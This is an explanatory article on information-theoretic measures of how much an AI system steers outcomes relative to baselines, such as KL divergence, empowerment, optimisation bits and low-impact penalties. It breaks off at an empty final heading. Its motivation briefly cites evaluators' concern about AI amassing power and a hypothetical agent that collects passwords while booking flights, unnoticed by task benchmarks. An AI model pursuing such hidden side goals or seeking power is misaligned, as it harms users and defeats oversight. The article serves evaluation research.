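# Measuring how much an AI system steers its environment relative to counterfactual baselines

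## What does it mean to measure how much a system steers?

An AI system steers its environment to the extent that outcomes differ from what they would have been if something less informed, or nothing at all, had acted in its place. A strong chess program steers the game towards positions it can win. A program that plays random legal moves also changes the board, but not towards any particular outcome. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a powerful intelligence in these terms and proposes measuring, in bits, how small a target it hits. The tools for this come from information theory, and people in control theory, robotics and AI safety have since combined them in different ways.

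Evaluators want to measure steering because task scores, the usual alternative, cover only the goals that somebody wrote down. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) points out that benchmarks for language-model agents (language models that act over many steps, for instance by browsing the web) take a lot of labour to design and can miss an agent that pursues something outside the list of tasks. For example, a benchmark that scores only flight bookings would give full marks to an agent that also collects passwords while it books. Evaluators also worry about AIs amassing power, and *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) notes that nobody can recognise when this is happening without some way of measuring power.

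### The set-up

An environment starts in some state X, which varies from run to run. A policy, meaning a rule (possibly a random one) for choosing actions from what the system has observed, picks an action A. An outcome Y follows. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, model control in this way, with a controller that takes a system from an initial state to a final one. The probability of a whole run is then a product:

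p(x) · p(a | x) · p(y | x, a)

Here p(x) is the probability that the environment starts in state x, p(a | x) is the policy, and p(y | x, a) is the environment's response. If the policy does not depend on the state, p(a | x) reduces to p(a). Touchette and Lloyd call this open-loop control and give the example of a hand brake, which does the same thing whatever the car is doing. We call it a blind policy.

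Measuring steering is a controlled experiment. The evaluator runs the environment many times with the tested system and many times with a baseline policy in its place, then compares the two distributions of Y. Only the policy, p(a | x), changes between the two sets of runs, so it accounts for any difference in the distributions.

As a running example, suppose a package is equally likely to be on any of eight shelves, and an agent can go to one shelf and bring back what it finds. An agent that can see the package fetches it 7 times in 8, while a blind policy that chooses a shelf at random fetches it once in 8. The random chooser is the baseline policy, and Y is whether the package arrives.

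### Putting numbers on the difference

The simplest measure is lift, the factor by which the agent raises the probability of success. Here the probability rises from 1/8 to 7/8, so the lift is 7, or log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits, where each bit is a doubling. Lift covers only one chosen set of outcomes, and an evaluator may want to compare the full distributions, p for the agent and q for the baseline.

Total variation distance adds up the gaps between them and halves the sum:

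TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between any event's probability under p and under q. For the shelves, it is ½ (|7/8 − 1/8| + |1/8 − 7/8|) = 0.75. Suppose a fair coin flip decides which policy runs, and an observer who sees only the outcome of that one run guesses which policy it was. The best guessing strategy is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, which is 87.5% here.

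KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, with the average taken under p:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y) / q(y)]

For the shelves this is (7/8) log₂ 7 + (1/8) log₂ (1/7) = 2.11 bits. It comes out below the 2.81 bits of the lift because the agent's occasional failures count against it: failure is much more typical of the random chooser. One can read KL divergence as the evidence that an average run supplies for the agent having acted rather than the baseline. Unlike total variation it has no upper limit, and the order of p and q matters. (In this example both orders happen to give 2.11. For an agent that never failed, KL(p ‖ q) would be 3 bits and KL(q ‖ p) would be infinite, since the random chooser often does something that such an agent never does.)

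Mutual information needs one more definition. The entropy of a variable is the average surprise at learning its value, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). Eight equally likely shelves have an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy is no measure of steering by itself: whether the package arrives has an entropy of 0.54 bits under the sighted agent and 0.54 bits under the random chooser, because reliable success and reliable failure are equally predictable. What helps is a difference of entropies. Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable on learning another:

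I(X; A) = H(A) − H(A | X)

where H(A | X) is the entropy left in the agent's choice once the package's shelf is known. Suppose the agent's errors fall evenly over the seven wrong shelves. Its choices, taken over many runs, are then spread evenly over all eight shelves, so H(A) is 3 bits. Given the package's location, 0.89 bits of uncertainty remain. The mutual information is 2.11 bits. For the random chooser it is zero, as it is for every blind policy.

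An inequality proved by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues explains why 2.11 has turned up twice. It applies to a person with a hidden goal, drawn from a list of equally likely ones. What happens must carry at least as much information about the goal as the KL divergence between the person's success rate and the rate expected by chance. The inequality covers the example if the package's shelf is treated as the hidden goal. The information equals this bound when errors are evenly spread and exceeds it otherwise, as the table shows for four policies.

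| Policy | Success | Lift | Total variation | KL divergence | I(shelf; choice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random chooser | 1/8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sighted, errors spread evenly | 7/8 | 7 | 0.75 | 2.11 bits | 2.11 bits |
| Sighted, errors always one shelf to the right | 7/8 | 7 | 0.75 | 2.11 bits | 2.46 bits |
| Always one shelf to the right (from the last, back to the first) | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.19 bits | 3 bits |

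The agent in the bottom row always goes to the shelf beside the package. It uses perfect information about where the package is but never brings it back, so mutual information is at its maximum while success is at its minimum. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make the same point with a two-goal interface that works 90% of the time. If its controls are swapped, outcomes still carry 0.9 bits of information about the user's goal, but the user never gets what they want. High mutual information therefore shows that behaviour depends on the state, but not whether that dependence helps anyone.

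### A score, two kinds of steering, and goal-directedness

A task score does not compare the agent with a baseline. The sighted agent scores 7/8, but if seven of the eight shelves held identical packages, a random chooser would also score 7/8, and the sighted agent's steering, measured on success, would be zero. A task score can also miss steering that doesn't affect success. Suppose the sighted agent always leaves the loading door open, while the random chooser does so half the time. The sighted agent still scores 7/8, but the KL divergence of its distribution over the door's state from the random chooser's is one bit.

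The figures in the table describe exercised steering, the difference a system makes with the policy it actually follows. Available steering is the largest difference it could make with any policy open to it. The best-known measure of this kind is empowerment, which Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, present as a way of quantifying how well an agent keeps its options open. It is the mutual information between an agent's actions and what its sensors later register, maximised over every way of choosing the actions:

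C = max over p(a) of I(A; Y)

In a world without chance this is just the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Note that the mutual information here links the action to what comes after it, whereas the 2.11 bits above link the action to what came before. (Song and colleagues drop the maximum and average over the agent's actual behaviour, which they call effective empowerment.)

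The gap between exercised and available influence can be wide. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect and one a different effect. If the agent picks uniformly at random, the mutual information between action and result is about 0.08 bits. Its empowerment is 1 bit, because it could choose between the two results at will. The gap is smaller in less contrived settings. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 random one-step situations in which a person with one of five goals takes the best of eight actions. On average, the person had 0.585 bits of influence available and exercised 0.497. Even so, in batches of 50 situations, the situation with the most available influence was also the one with the most exercised influence only 57.8% of the time.

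Counting every policy open to an agent can overstate its power, because the agent may not know which one would succeed. Turner, Smith and colleagues point out in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) that some policy would have the reader pick a winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to conclude that the reader has the power to win the lottery. They therefore count only the best policy the agent knows about. In the shelf example, an agent with the lights off can still go to any shelf it likes, so its empowerment over where it ends up is still 3 bits. But no policy it can follow in the dark will fetch the package more than one time in 8, so its available steering on success, measured against the random chooser, is zero.

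Goal-directedness is different from steering, and researchers have defined it in more than one way. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as goal-directed to the extent that assuming it pursues some goal predicts its actions better than chance. In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right. A mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits, and one that always does so scores the maximum of 1 bit. In this simple case, the scores equal the KL divergence between how often the mouse gets the cheese and how often a random mouse does. The two measures can differ when something else affects whether the mouse gets the cheese. If a cat snatches the cheese nine times in ten, a mouse that always heads for it still scores 1 bit, because its actions are as predictable as before. But it gets the cheese only 10% of the time,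 compared with 5% for a random mouse, so it steers very little, with a KL divergence of only 0.03 bits.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tie the idea to ability instead. They define goal-directedness as the share of its capabilities that a model puts to use:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance its capabilities allow − random performance)

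If the sighted agent's camera misreads the shelf one time in 8, then 7/8 is the best it can do, and it scores 1. If the camera is perfect, the same behaviour scores 0.86, even though the agent steers just as much. When Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models on stacking blocks in spring 2025, every model measured the blocks fewer times when measuring was one step of a larger job than when it was the whole job. On a task that mixed planning with building, no model performed perfectly, yet two scored as highly goal-directed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that without such a correction for ability, an agent that consistently fails because it lacks skill may appear to lack goals.

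### What an evaluator has to choose

Anyone who reports a figure for steering has chosen a measure, a baseline policy, an outcome variable and an estimator, even if they don't say so. In the table above, an agent that never fetches the package scores from 0.19 to 3 bits, depending on the measure.

The choice of baseline matters at least as much. The sighted agent's KL divergence on success is 2.11 bits against the random chooser, but only 0.07 bits against an older agent that succeeds 6 times in 8. It is infinite against a switched-off agent, because packages never arrive by themselves.

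The evaluator compares distributions of an outcome variable, which is a feature of the environment at a stated time. Suppose the evaluator records which shelf the agent went to, and not whether the package arrived. Over many runs, the sighted agent and the random chooser visit every shelf equally often, so every measure of the difference between their distributions is zero. MacDermott and colleagues concede that their own measure may similarly be misleadingly low if a system aims at a variable that nobody thought to include. An evaluator can therefore measure steering without listing the system's possible goals, but must still choose which variables to record, and can miss steering that affects only the variables left out.

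Outside toy examples, the true probabilities are unknown, so the estimator calculates a figure from a limited number of runs. The obvious method is the plug-in estimate, which uses observed frequencies in place of probabilities in the formula. With eight runs of the random chooser, there is about a one-in-three chance that it never fetches the package. The plug-in estimate of the lift is then infinite if the sighted agent has succeeded at least once, although the true lift is 7.

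## How can steering be scored when the goal is known?

An evaluator who knows what a system is trying to achieve can rank the possible outcomes from worst to best and see how far up the ranking the system gets. Most proposals for turning this into a number start from *Measuring Optimization Power*. Yudkowsky's measure takes three steps: rank the outcomes, find the probability that the baseline policy does at least as well as the system did, and take minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability. For an outcome y, with q again standing for the baseline's distribution,

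bits of optimisation(y) = −log₂ q(outcomes at least as good as y)

In the simplest version, the baseline reaches every outcome equally often, so the evaluator only has to count the outcomes at least as good as the one the system achieved. Suppose there are eight outcomes and the system gets the second best. Two of the eight are at least as good, so the system scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits. The best outcome would have scored 3 bits, the fourth best 1 bit and the worst 0. Each additional bit means the baseline is half as likely to do as well.

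If the baseline reaches some outcomes more often than others, the evaluator adds up the probabilities of the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, instead of counting those outcomes. If the baseline reaches one of the top two outcomes only once in 64 runs, the second-best outcome is worth 6 bits rather than 2. *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (Altair, 2023) gives the example of tossing three coins in the hope of heads. Three heads earn 3 bits. Two heads earn only 1 bit, because half of all tosses turn out at least that well, and one head earns 0.19 bits.

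In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), one contributor described a robot that scores 11 bits for tidying a room that would otherwise have had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy. Another objected that people who know how the robot works are not surprised to find the room tidy, so the bits seem to disappear as people learn more. A defender of the score replied that the bits measure the difference between the world with the robot and the world without it, which a controlled experiment can reveal.

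A policy's score is the average number of bits it earns over many runs. In the shelf example, fetching the package earns 3 bits and failing earns none, so the sighted agent averages 2.63 bits. The random chooser, which is the baseline, still averages 0.38 bits. Altair notes that a randomly chosen outcome has, in a sense, about one bit by default. To make the baseline score zero, an evaluator has to subtract its average from every policy's score.

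Yudkowsky also treats the bits as evidence that an optimiser was at work, since they measure how surprising an outcome at least that good would be without one. A commenter objected that the strength of the evidence depends on how probable the outcome is both with and without an optimiser. If any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, then an outcome worth 10 bits is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance alone would produce an outcome that good only once in 1,024 times. KL divergence avoids this problem because it compares each outcome's probability under both policies.

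### Competing against a random chooser

*A universal score for optimizers* looks for a score that would support claims such as that AlphaZero is better at Go than Deep Blue was at chess. Its C-score ranks actions. In a world without chance, for an agent that picks action a from a finite set,

C = −log₂ (number of actions at least as good as a / number of actions)

This equals the bits of optimisation when the baseline policy picks every action equally often. One can picture the agent playing against a random chooser, with the C-score as minus the logarithm of the chance that the random chooser does at least as well. Moving from the top 1% of actions to the top 0.1% adds 3.3 bits, as does moving from the top 10% to the top 1%. (For a strong agent that chance is too small to estimate by simply sampling random actions.)

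The score depends on how the evaluator divides up the actions. Going to the right shelf out of eight scores 3 bits. If the evaluator groups trips to the seven empty shelves into one action, leaving two actions in total, the same behaviour scores 1 bit.

Repetition raises the score too. In the post's example, an agent names a number from 1 to 10 and receives that number as its utility, a measure of how good the outcome is. If it names 8, three of the ten choices do at least as well, so it earns 1.74 bits. If it names 8 twice, its total is 16, which 15 of the 100 possible pairs match or beat, so it earns 2.74 bits. Over ten rounds the score rises to 8.47 bits, although the agent plays no better. The average of many random choices is usually close to 5.5, so an average of 8 gets harder to match by luck as the rounds add up.

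A commenter suggested that the competitor be a randomly drawn computer program, with shorter programs more likely, instead of random actions. A program that always names 9 then has some fixed probability of being drawn. It beats the agent however long the game lasts, so the agent's score can't grow without limit.

### Rarity, effort and value

People often explain bits of optimisation as the number of random tries it would take to match a result. Armstrong (2012), in *How to measure optimisation power*, asked what counts as a random try. The answer changes the number, because random letters form a readable sentence far less often than random words do. Choosing what to randomise is therefore part of choosing a baseline policy.

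Armstrong also objected that the bits measure how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. An AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one, but only slightly better, is nothing to fear. One reply attributed this to the problem rather than to a fault in the measure. For example, if half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 out of a possible 1, a single bit is enough to get one of them, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. That seems right, but it means an evaluator can't tell from the bits alone whether the steering matters.

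The formula has no term for time or computing power, and a critic in the same discussion objected that exhaustive search, which tries every possibility, would get the highest possible score. Armstrong replied that resources count indirectly, because the score depends on the outcome the system achieves. If somebody is going to smash an AI in a year and its search takes longer, the AI scores zero. The critic largely accepted this, but pointed out that ten minutes of exhaustive search and ten years would get different scores. The score therefore measures a whole system, including its hardware and deadline, rather than an algorithm alone.

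The bits also don't measure how sophisticated the algorithm is. Another commenter compared finding the missing number in a sum, which is trivial, with finding truth values that make a logical formula true, for which nobody knows a fast general method. The two problems can be set up so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, and then solving either earns the same number of bits. This is a serious defect in a measure of intelligence, but less serious in a measure of steering, which concerns how much difference a system makes and not how it does so.

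### What a ranking leaves out

The C-score ranks actions by utility and ignores how far apart the utilities are. A critic gave the example of two agents with three actions each. The first can get a utility of 0, 0.9 or 1 and takes 0.9, while the second can get 0, 0.1 or 1 and takes 0.1. Both score 0.58 bits. *A universal score for optimizers* leans towards calling them equally good optimisers, because in a game without chance, any utilities in the same order describe the same preferences. The critic answered that an agent with complete information has no reason to miss the best action. If the agents are unsure what their actions will lead to, a small misjudgement could explain the first agent's choice, but only a large one could explain the second's.

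A ranking also can't always settle choices between uncertain outcomes. Suppose five outcomes are ranked from A (the worst) to E (the best). Whether a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D is better than a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E depends on how much better E is than D, which the ranking doesn't specify. Altair, who gives this example, concludes that agents need utilities to choose between gambles, but that optimisation in general doesn't require them. On this view, optimisation is any movement up a ranking, including a ball rolling into a basin. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) objects that most interesting environments are unpredictable in practice, so anyone measuring optimisation in them will need numerical values anyway.

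Averaging the bits over many runs to get round this amounts to using the bits as utilities, which can favour a policy with lower expected (average) utility. *Optimisation Measures* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) gives an example with three outcomes, whose utilities are 0, 3 and 4. The baseline reaches each a third of the time, so they are worth 0, 0.58 and 1.58 bits. A policy that always gets the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and earns 0.58 bits. A policy that gets the best outcome half the time and the worst the other half has an expected utility of 2 but earns 0.79 bits.

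The baseline has an expected utility of 2.33 and averages 0.72 bits. The gamble therefore scores more bits than the baseline despite its lower expected utility, and the safe policy scores fewer bits despite its higher expected utility. This happens because the middle outcome is 75% of the way from worst to best in utility, but only 37% of the way in bits.

As a possible fix, Yudkowsky suggests ranking whole plans by expected utility when the evaluator knows, or has measured, what each plan leads to. If the baseline picks at random among three plans, each of which guarantees one of the outcomes, the safe policy and the gamble both score 0.58 bits, because two of the three plans are at least as good as each of them. A worse plan can no longer score higher than a better one, but the two can tie.

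*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries weighting the baseline's probabilities by utility, measured from the worst outcome. The score is then minus the logarithm of the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. In the three-outcome example, the best outcome accounts for 4/7 of it and earns 0.81 bits. The trouble is that the score depends on what the worst outcome is, even if that outcome never happens. Adding an impossible outcome with a utility of −1,000 makes the three weights almost equal, and the best outcome goes back to earning 1.58 bits, as if there were no utilities. (The post gives the effect as a score that falls towards zero, but its formula leads back to the unweighted score.)

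### Six requirements and what they rule out

*Optimisation Measures* is the sequel to that post, and it approaches the problem from the other end. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel list what they want from a measure and work out what is left. The score may depend on the baseline's distribution q, the tested policy's distribution p and the utility function u, and they ask for six properties:

1. Small changes in q, p or u change the score only slightly.
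2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. So does adding the same number to every utility.
4. The score is zero if p and q have the same expected utility.
5. Higher expected utility always means a higher score.
6. If a policy flips a coin, fair or not, to decide which of two other policies to follow, its score is the correspondingly weighted average of theirs.

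The second and third requirements reflect a standard result by von Neumann and Morgenstern. An agent's choices between gambles determine its utility function except for its unit and zero point, which are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit. A seventh, informal requirement is that the measure be "interesting and not weird". Among other things, it should not just repeat expected utility.

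The first six requirements nearly rule out the seventh. The proof starts from the sixth. Any distribution is a mixture of outcomes that each occur with certainty, so a policy's score must be an average of the scores of single outcomes, written s(y) for outcome y.

Now take the utilities 0, 3 and 4 again. Getting 3 for certain has the same expected utility as a gamble with a 3/4 chance of 4 and a 1/4 chance of 0. These two must have the same score. If the gamble scored higher, one could reduce its chance of winning by a sliver, and it would still score higher than the certain 3 while having a lower expected utility, which the fifth requirement forbids. The same argument works in reverse if the gamble scored lower. So s(middle) lies exactly three quarters of the way from s(worst) to s(best), just as the utility does. This holds for any outcome, which means that s(y) = α·u(y) + β for some positive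 α. The fourth requirement fixes β, and the result is

score = α · (expected utility under p − expected utility under q)

Only α is left to choose. It may depend on q and u, but must halve if all the utilities double. The argument assumes that the outcomes are not all equally good. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel accept that some subtle choice of α might still be interesting, but consider the result moderately strong evidence against it.

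Several natural scores have this form. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposed dividing the gain by the standard deviation of utility under the baseline. The sighted agent is then 2.27 standard deviations better than the random chooser, and the tidying robot is 45 standard deviations better than an empty room. For strong optimisers, the same commenter suggested a scale where the baseline scores 0 and the best possible outcome scores 1. On that scale, the agent scores 0.86 and the robot scores 1. Researchers have long scored game-playing AI in a similar way. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cites 2015 work by Mnih and colleagues that puts random play at 0 and a human player at 1.

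An earlier proposal, Altair's *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012), fails the third requirement. Altair wanted the score to have the same sign as the change in expected utility, and wanted constant optimisation to produce exponential growth. The proposed score divides the rate of change of expected utility by the absolute value of expected utility. An agent that raises expected utility from 10 to 11 in one step thus scores about 10%. Adding 90 to every utility doesn't change the agent's preferences, but the rise is then from 100 to 101 and the score drops to about 1%. Altair defended the formula by suggesting that utility might have a natural zero, the point at which an optimiser has no resources and can do nothing. A commenter disputed the need for exponential growth and preferred the plain rate of change.

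Others question the requirements themselves. One reader asked why robbing somebody at gunpoint should count as less optimisation than a menial job that may pay more, when the robbery may be harder to get away with. The reply in the discussion of *Optimisation Measures* was that one may want to credit only useful optimisation, however difficult the alternative is. An evaluator who wants to know how far a system advances a known goal therefore has good reason to keep the fifth requirement, but should probably reject it if the aim is to find out whether the system can bring about difficult outcomes.

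### The least disturbance that would do as well

Scott Garrabrant, whose suggestion MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel develop, would drop the sixth requirement instead. The idea is to start with a measure of disturbance that has nothing to do with goals, here KL divergence from the baseline. The score is the smallest disturbance that would have been enough to do at least as well:

score = minimum of KL(q ‖ r), over all distributions r with expected utility at least as high as under p

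Changes that don't improve the result don't raise Garrabrant's score, however large they are. For instance, the sighted agent's habit of leaving the loading door open raises the ordinary KL divergence, but Garrabrant's score stays at 2.11 bits because some other distribution achieves the same success and leaves the door as it was.

If a policy does worse than the baseline, its score is the negative of the smallest disturbance that would raise its expected utility to the baseline's. The scores compare as follows for the three outcomes with utilities of 0, 3 and 4.

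| Policy | Expected utility | Bits of optimisation | Gain in standard deviations | Garrabrant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the middle outcome | 3 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.14 bits |
| Best or worst, half the time each | 2 | 0.79 | −0.20 | −0.02 bits |
| Baseline, each a third of the time | 2.33 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |

The safe policy scores only 0.14 bits because a small shift in the distribution of outcomes gives the same expected utility, 3. The shifted distribution has the worst outcome a sixth of the time, the middle one a third of the time and the best one half the time.

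Without the sixth requirement, a single outcome has no score, so an evaluator has to estimate the whole distribution of outcomes first and can't just score each run and average the results. For example, an agent whose camera works on half the runs, and which chooses at random on the rest, fetches the package half the time. Averaging the scores of the sighted agent and the random chooser would give 1.05 bits, but Garrabrant's score for the mixture is 0.46 bits.

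The score also has the practical drawback of being infinite for an agent that never fails to fetch the package, because q comes first in the KL divergence. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel say other measures of disturbance would be possible.

### Utility as the length of a description

Wentworth found another way to connect utility with bits. In information theory, an efficient code gives short descriptions to common things and long ones to rare things, much as Morse code uses a single dot for the letter E. An outcome with probability m(y) gets a description of −log₂ m(y) bits. Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, turns a utility function into a probability distribution in which better outcomes are more likely:

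m(y) = 2^(α·u(y)) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The description of y then has a length of log₂ Z − α·u(y). Each extra unit of utility shortens it by α bits, so maximising expected utility is the same as minimising the average length. For example, a builder with a code in which houses have short descriptions and heaps of timber have long ones can shorten the description of the world by turning the timber into a house.

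With α = 1, outcomes with utilities of 0, 3 and 4 take 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits to describe. The safe policy averages 1.64 bits and the gamble 2.64, so the safe policy now scores better, as it should. It saves 0.67 bits compared with the baseline's average of 2.31. But with α = 10 it saves 6.67 bits, and the agent's preferences give no reason to choose one value of α over the other.

Wentworth acknowledges this freedom. The "bits" here are really units of utility, and they don't measure how much optimisation has taken place. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suspected that real systems have a natural scale, a size of gain below which they only weakly favour the better option, and another asked where an evaluator would find that scale.

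The translation does let us break a goal into parts. The average description length equals the entropy of the outcomes plus the KL divergence between the outcomes and the target distribution m. An agent can therefore make progress by making the world more predictable or by making it look more like m.

### Adding up steering over successive steps

Most real tasks take many steps, but the measures above score only one result. The simplest extension is to add up a score for each decision, as MacDermott and colleagues do in their measure of goal-directedness. Each decision's score is the logarithm of the probability that a model of a goal-seeking agent gives to the action, minus the logarithm of the action's probability under uniform chance. A mouse that always chooses correctly at ten separate left-or-right turns scores 10 bits, compared with 1 bit for a single turn. The measure has no sign,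 so a mouse that consistently avoids the cheese scores just as high. MacDermott and colleagues mention multiplying by the sign of the gain over random play as a remedy.

*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* shows why ranking states is not enough to compare whole runs. Suppose one run reaches the best of eight states and then drops to the seventh best and stays there, while another stays at the fourth best throughout. The first run ranks higher if runs are judged by their best state, but lower if they are judged by their worst. Requiring every state to be at least as good as the one before would exclude agents that accept a temporary loss for a later gain. Altair replies that one should never combine states across a run, because only the later state matters. If an agent values having once been somewhere, its memory of having been there is part of the later state.

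Altair's own measures compare two moments. Relative optimisation is the later state's bits of optimisation minus the earlier state's. Moving from the worst of eight equally likely states to the fourth best scores 1 bit, moving on to the second best adds another, and reaching the best adds a third, for a total of 3 bits if the evaluator uses the same baseline distribution throughout. But the total depends only on the start and the end, so an agent that keeps a package on its shelf while an earthquake shakes the building scores zero.

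Counterfactual optimisation is meant to correct for what happens by default. In *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023), Altair subtracts the average relative optimisation over many starting states:

counterfactual optimisation = gain in this run − average gain over the chosen starting states

If states typically slip by one bit over the same period, holding steady now scores one bit. If a probe rolls to the bottom of a crater and probes from everywhere else in the crater roll down too, most of its gain cancels out. The evaluator changes where the system starts but not its policy, so this is not quite a controlled experiment. Altair also proposes dividing the bits by the time taken. That rate can be negative for a while if an agent is investing in, for example, knowledge or resources.

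The evaluator can get closer to the controlled experiment by running a reference agent in the same environment and using how often it reaches each state at each moment as the baseline for that moment. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* describes this option and then sums the bits, either up to a fixed time or with later steps counting for less. This is ordinary reward maximisation with the bits as the reward. The evaluator again has to choose how far ahead to look and how much weight to give later steps.

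An alternative is to compare each step with the best available one. For language-model agents looking for a goal on a grid, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports the share of actions that were optimal and how far the agent's action probabilities were from those of an optimal policy. The share of optimal actions fell as grids grew larger, obstacles denser and the goal more distant. Comparing actions with optimal ones shows where an agent goes wrong, but not how much it steers. On an open grid with the goal diagonally ahead, for example, two of the four possible moves bring the agent closer, so an agent moving at random would choose an optimal action half the time.

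MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel leave the problem of successive steps open, but suggest one condition. If one stage of optimisation changes distribution 1 into distribution 2, and a second changes 2 into 3, their scores should add up to the score for going directly from 1 to 3. In the shelves example, suppose a first upgrade raises the success rate from 1/8 to 6/8, and a second raises it to 7/8. Garrabrant's score fails the condition, giving 1.26 bits for the first upgrade and 0.08 for the second, but 2.11 for both together. The gain in the success rate does add up (0.625 + 0.125 = 0.75), as does the logarithm of the lift (2.58 + 0.22 = 2.81 bits, after rounding). However, the gain in the success rate is again the gain in expected utility, and lift covers only one chosen set of outcomes.

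## Can steering be measured when the goal is unknown?

An evaluator who doesn't know what a system is after can't rank outcomes, but can still compare what happens with the system and without it. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed such a comparison as a way to stop a powerful AI from changing the world much. The AI would pay a penalty proportional to

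R = max over w of |P(w | AI on) − P(w | AI off)|

where w describes the world by the values of millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices in Shanghai. Nobody has to decide which values would be good.

Steering is hard to measure partly because any action changes something, and chaotic processes such as the weather can turn small changes into large ones. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on election day. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for Alice, who wins narrowly. Comparing probabilities instead of single histories handles this case, because the odds in such a close election are roughly even whether or not the AI makes breakfast. It doesn't handle cases where the agent adds noise to something that would otherwise have been stable.

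### How noise earns bits

Suppose a trolley stands in the first of eight bays along a wall. If nobody acts, it is still there an hour later with probability 0.99, and otherwise it is equally likely to be in any of the other seven. Now an agent pushes it to a bay chosen at random. With doing nothing as the baseline, the KL divergence is

(1/8) log₂ (0.125 / 0.99) + (7/8) log₂ (0.125 / 0.00143) = −0.37 + 5.64 = 5.27 bits

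This agent isn't steering the trolley anywhere in particular. A second agent always tries to push the trolley to the last bay, but its motor works only half the time. The second agent scores 3.73 bits, less than the random pusher.

The 5.27 bits mostly reflect how rarely the trolley moves by itself. If it stayed put with probability 0.9999, the same random pushing would score 11.08 bits, and if it never moved by itself, the score would be infinite. Gibbs and Su (2002) point out in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* that KL divergence adds up over independent variables. An agent that scrambles ten trolleys therefore scores 52.7 bits, while one that reliably parks a single trolley in a chosen bay scores only 9.45.

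A different distance might work better. Total variation, at least, never becomes infinite. Wasserstein distance, also called earth-mover distance, accounts for how far apart the outcomes are. It is the smallest average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The table gives the Wasserstein distance in bays.

| Agent | KL(p ‖ q) | KL(q ‖ p) | Total variation | Wasserstein |
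|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the trolley to a random bay | 5.27 bits | 2.89 bits | 0.87 | 3.46 |
| Aims for the last bay, motor works half the time | 3.73 bits | 0.99 bits | 0.50 | 3.48 |
| Always moves it to the last bay | 9.45 bits | infinite | 1.00 | 6.96 |
| Always moves it to the second bay | 9.45 bits | infinite | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Locks it in the first bay | 0.01 bits | infinite | 0.01 | 0.04 |

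Locking the trolley in place changes almost nothing, but KL(q ‖ p) is infinite because the lock rules out the drift that sometimes occurs when the trolley is left alone.

Only Wasserstein distance distinguishes the second bay from the last. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017), a paper on training generative models, shows the same difference with two parallel lines. As the lines move closer together, the Wasserstein distance between distributions on them shrinks to zero, but total variation and both KL divergences don't.

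But somebody has to supply the distances, and physical distance can be a poor guide to importance. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) retell an argument about an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth, shifting the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by displaced mass. They conclude that a measure of impact has to specify what matters to people.

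None of the distances filters out noise. Total variation, like KL divergence, ranks the random pusher above the agent with the unreliable motor, and Wasserstein distance puts the two almost level. Gibbs and Su also give equivalent definitions of two of the distances that explain why. Total variation is the largest difference in expected utility between the two distributions, over all utility functions with values between 0 and 1. Wasserstein distance is the largest difference over all utility functions that change by at most one unit per bay. Both therefore measure how far the agent advances whichever goal best fits its behaviour, and even random behaviour always fits some goal. For the random pusher, one such goal is to have the trolley anywhere but in the first bay. The pusher raises the chance of that from 0.01 to 0.875, and the difference is the 0.87 in the table.

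Armstrong and Levinstein suggest a version that restricts the maximum to utility functions people might actually hold. They also consider comparing the shapes of the distributions, since a powerful AI would probably concentrate the future on a few outcomes. This comparison would detect the agent that always reaches the last bay, but not the one with the unreliable motor. Its trolley ends up in the first and last bays about half the time each, which is less predictable than a trolley nobody touches.

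### Counting only rare and valid outcomes

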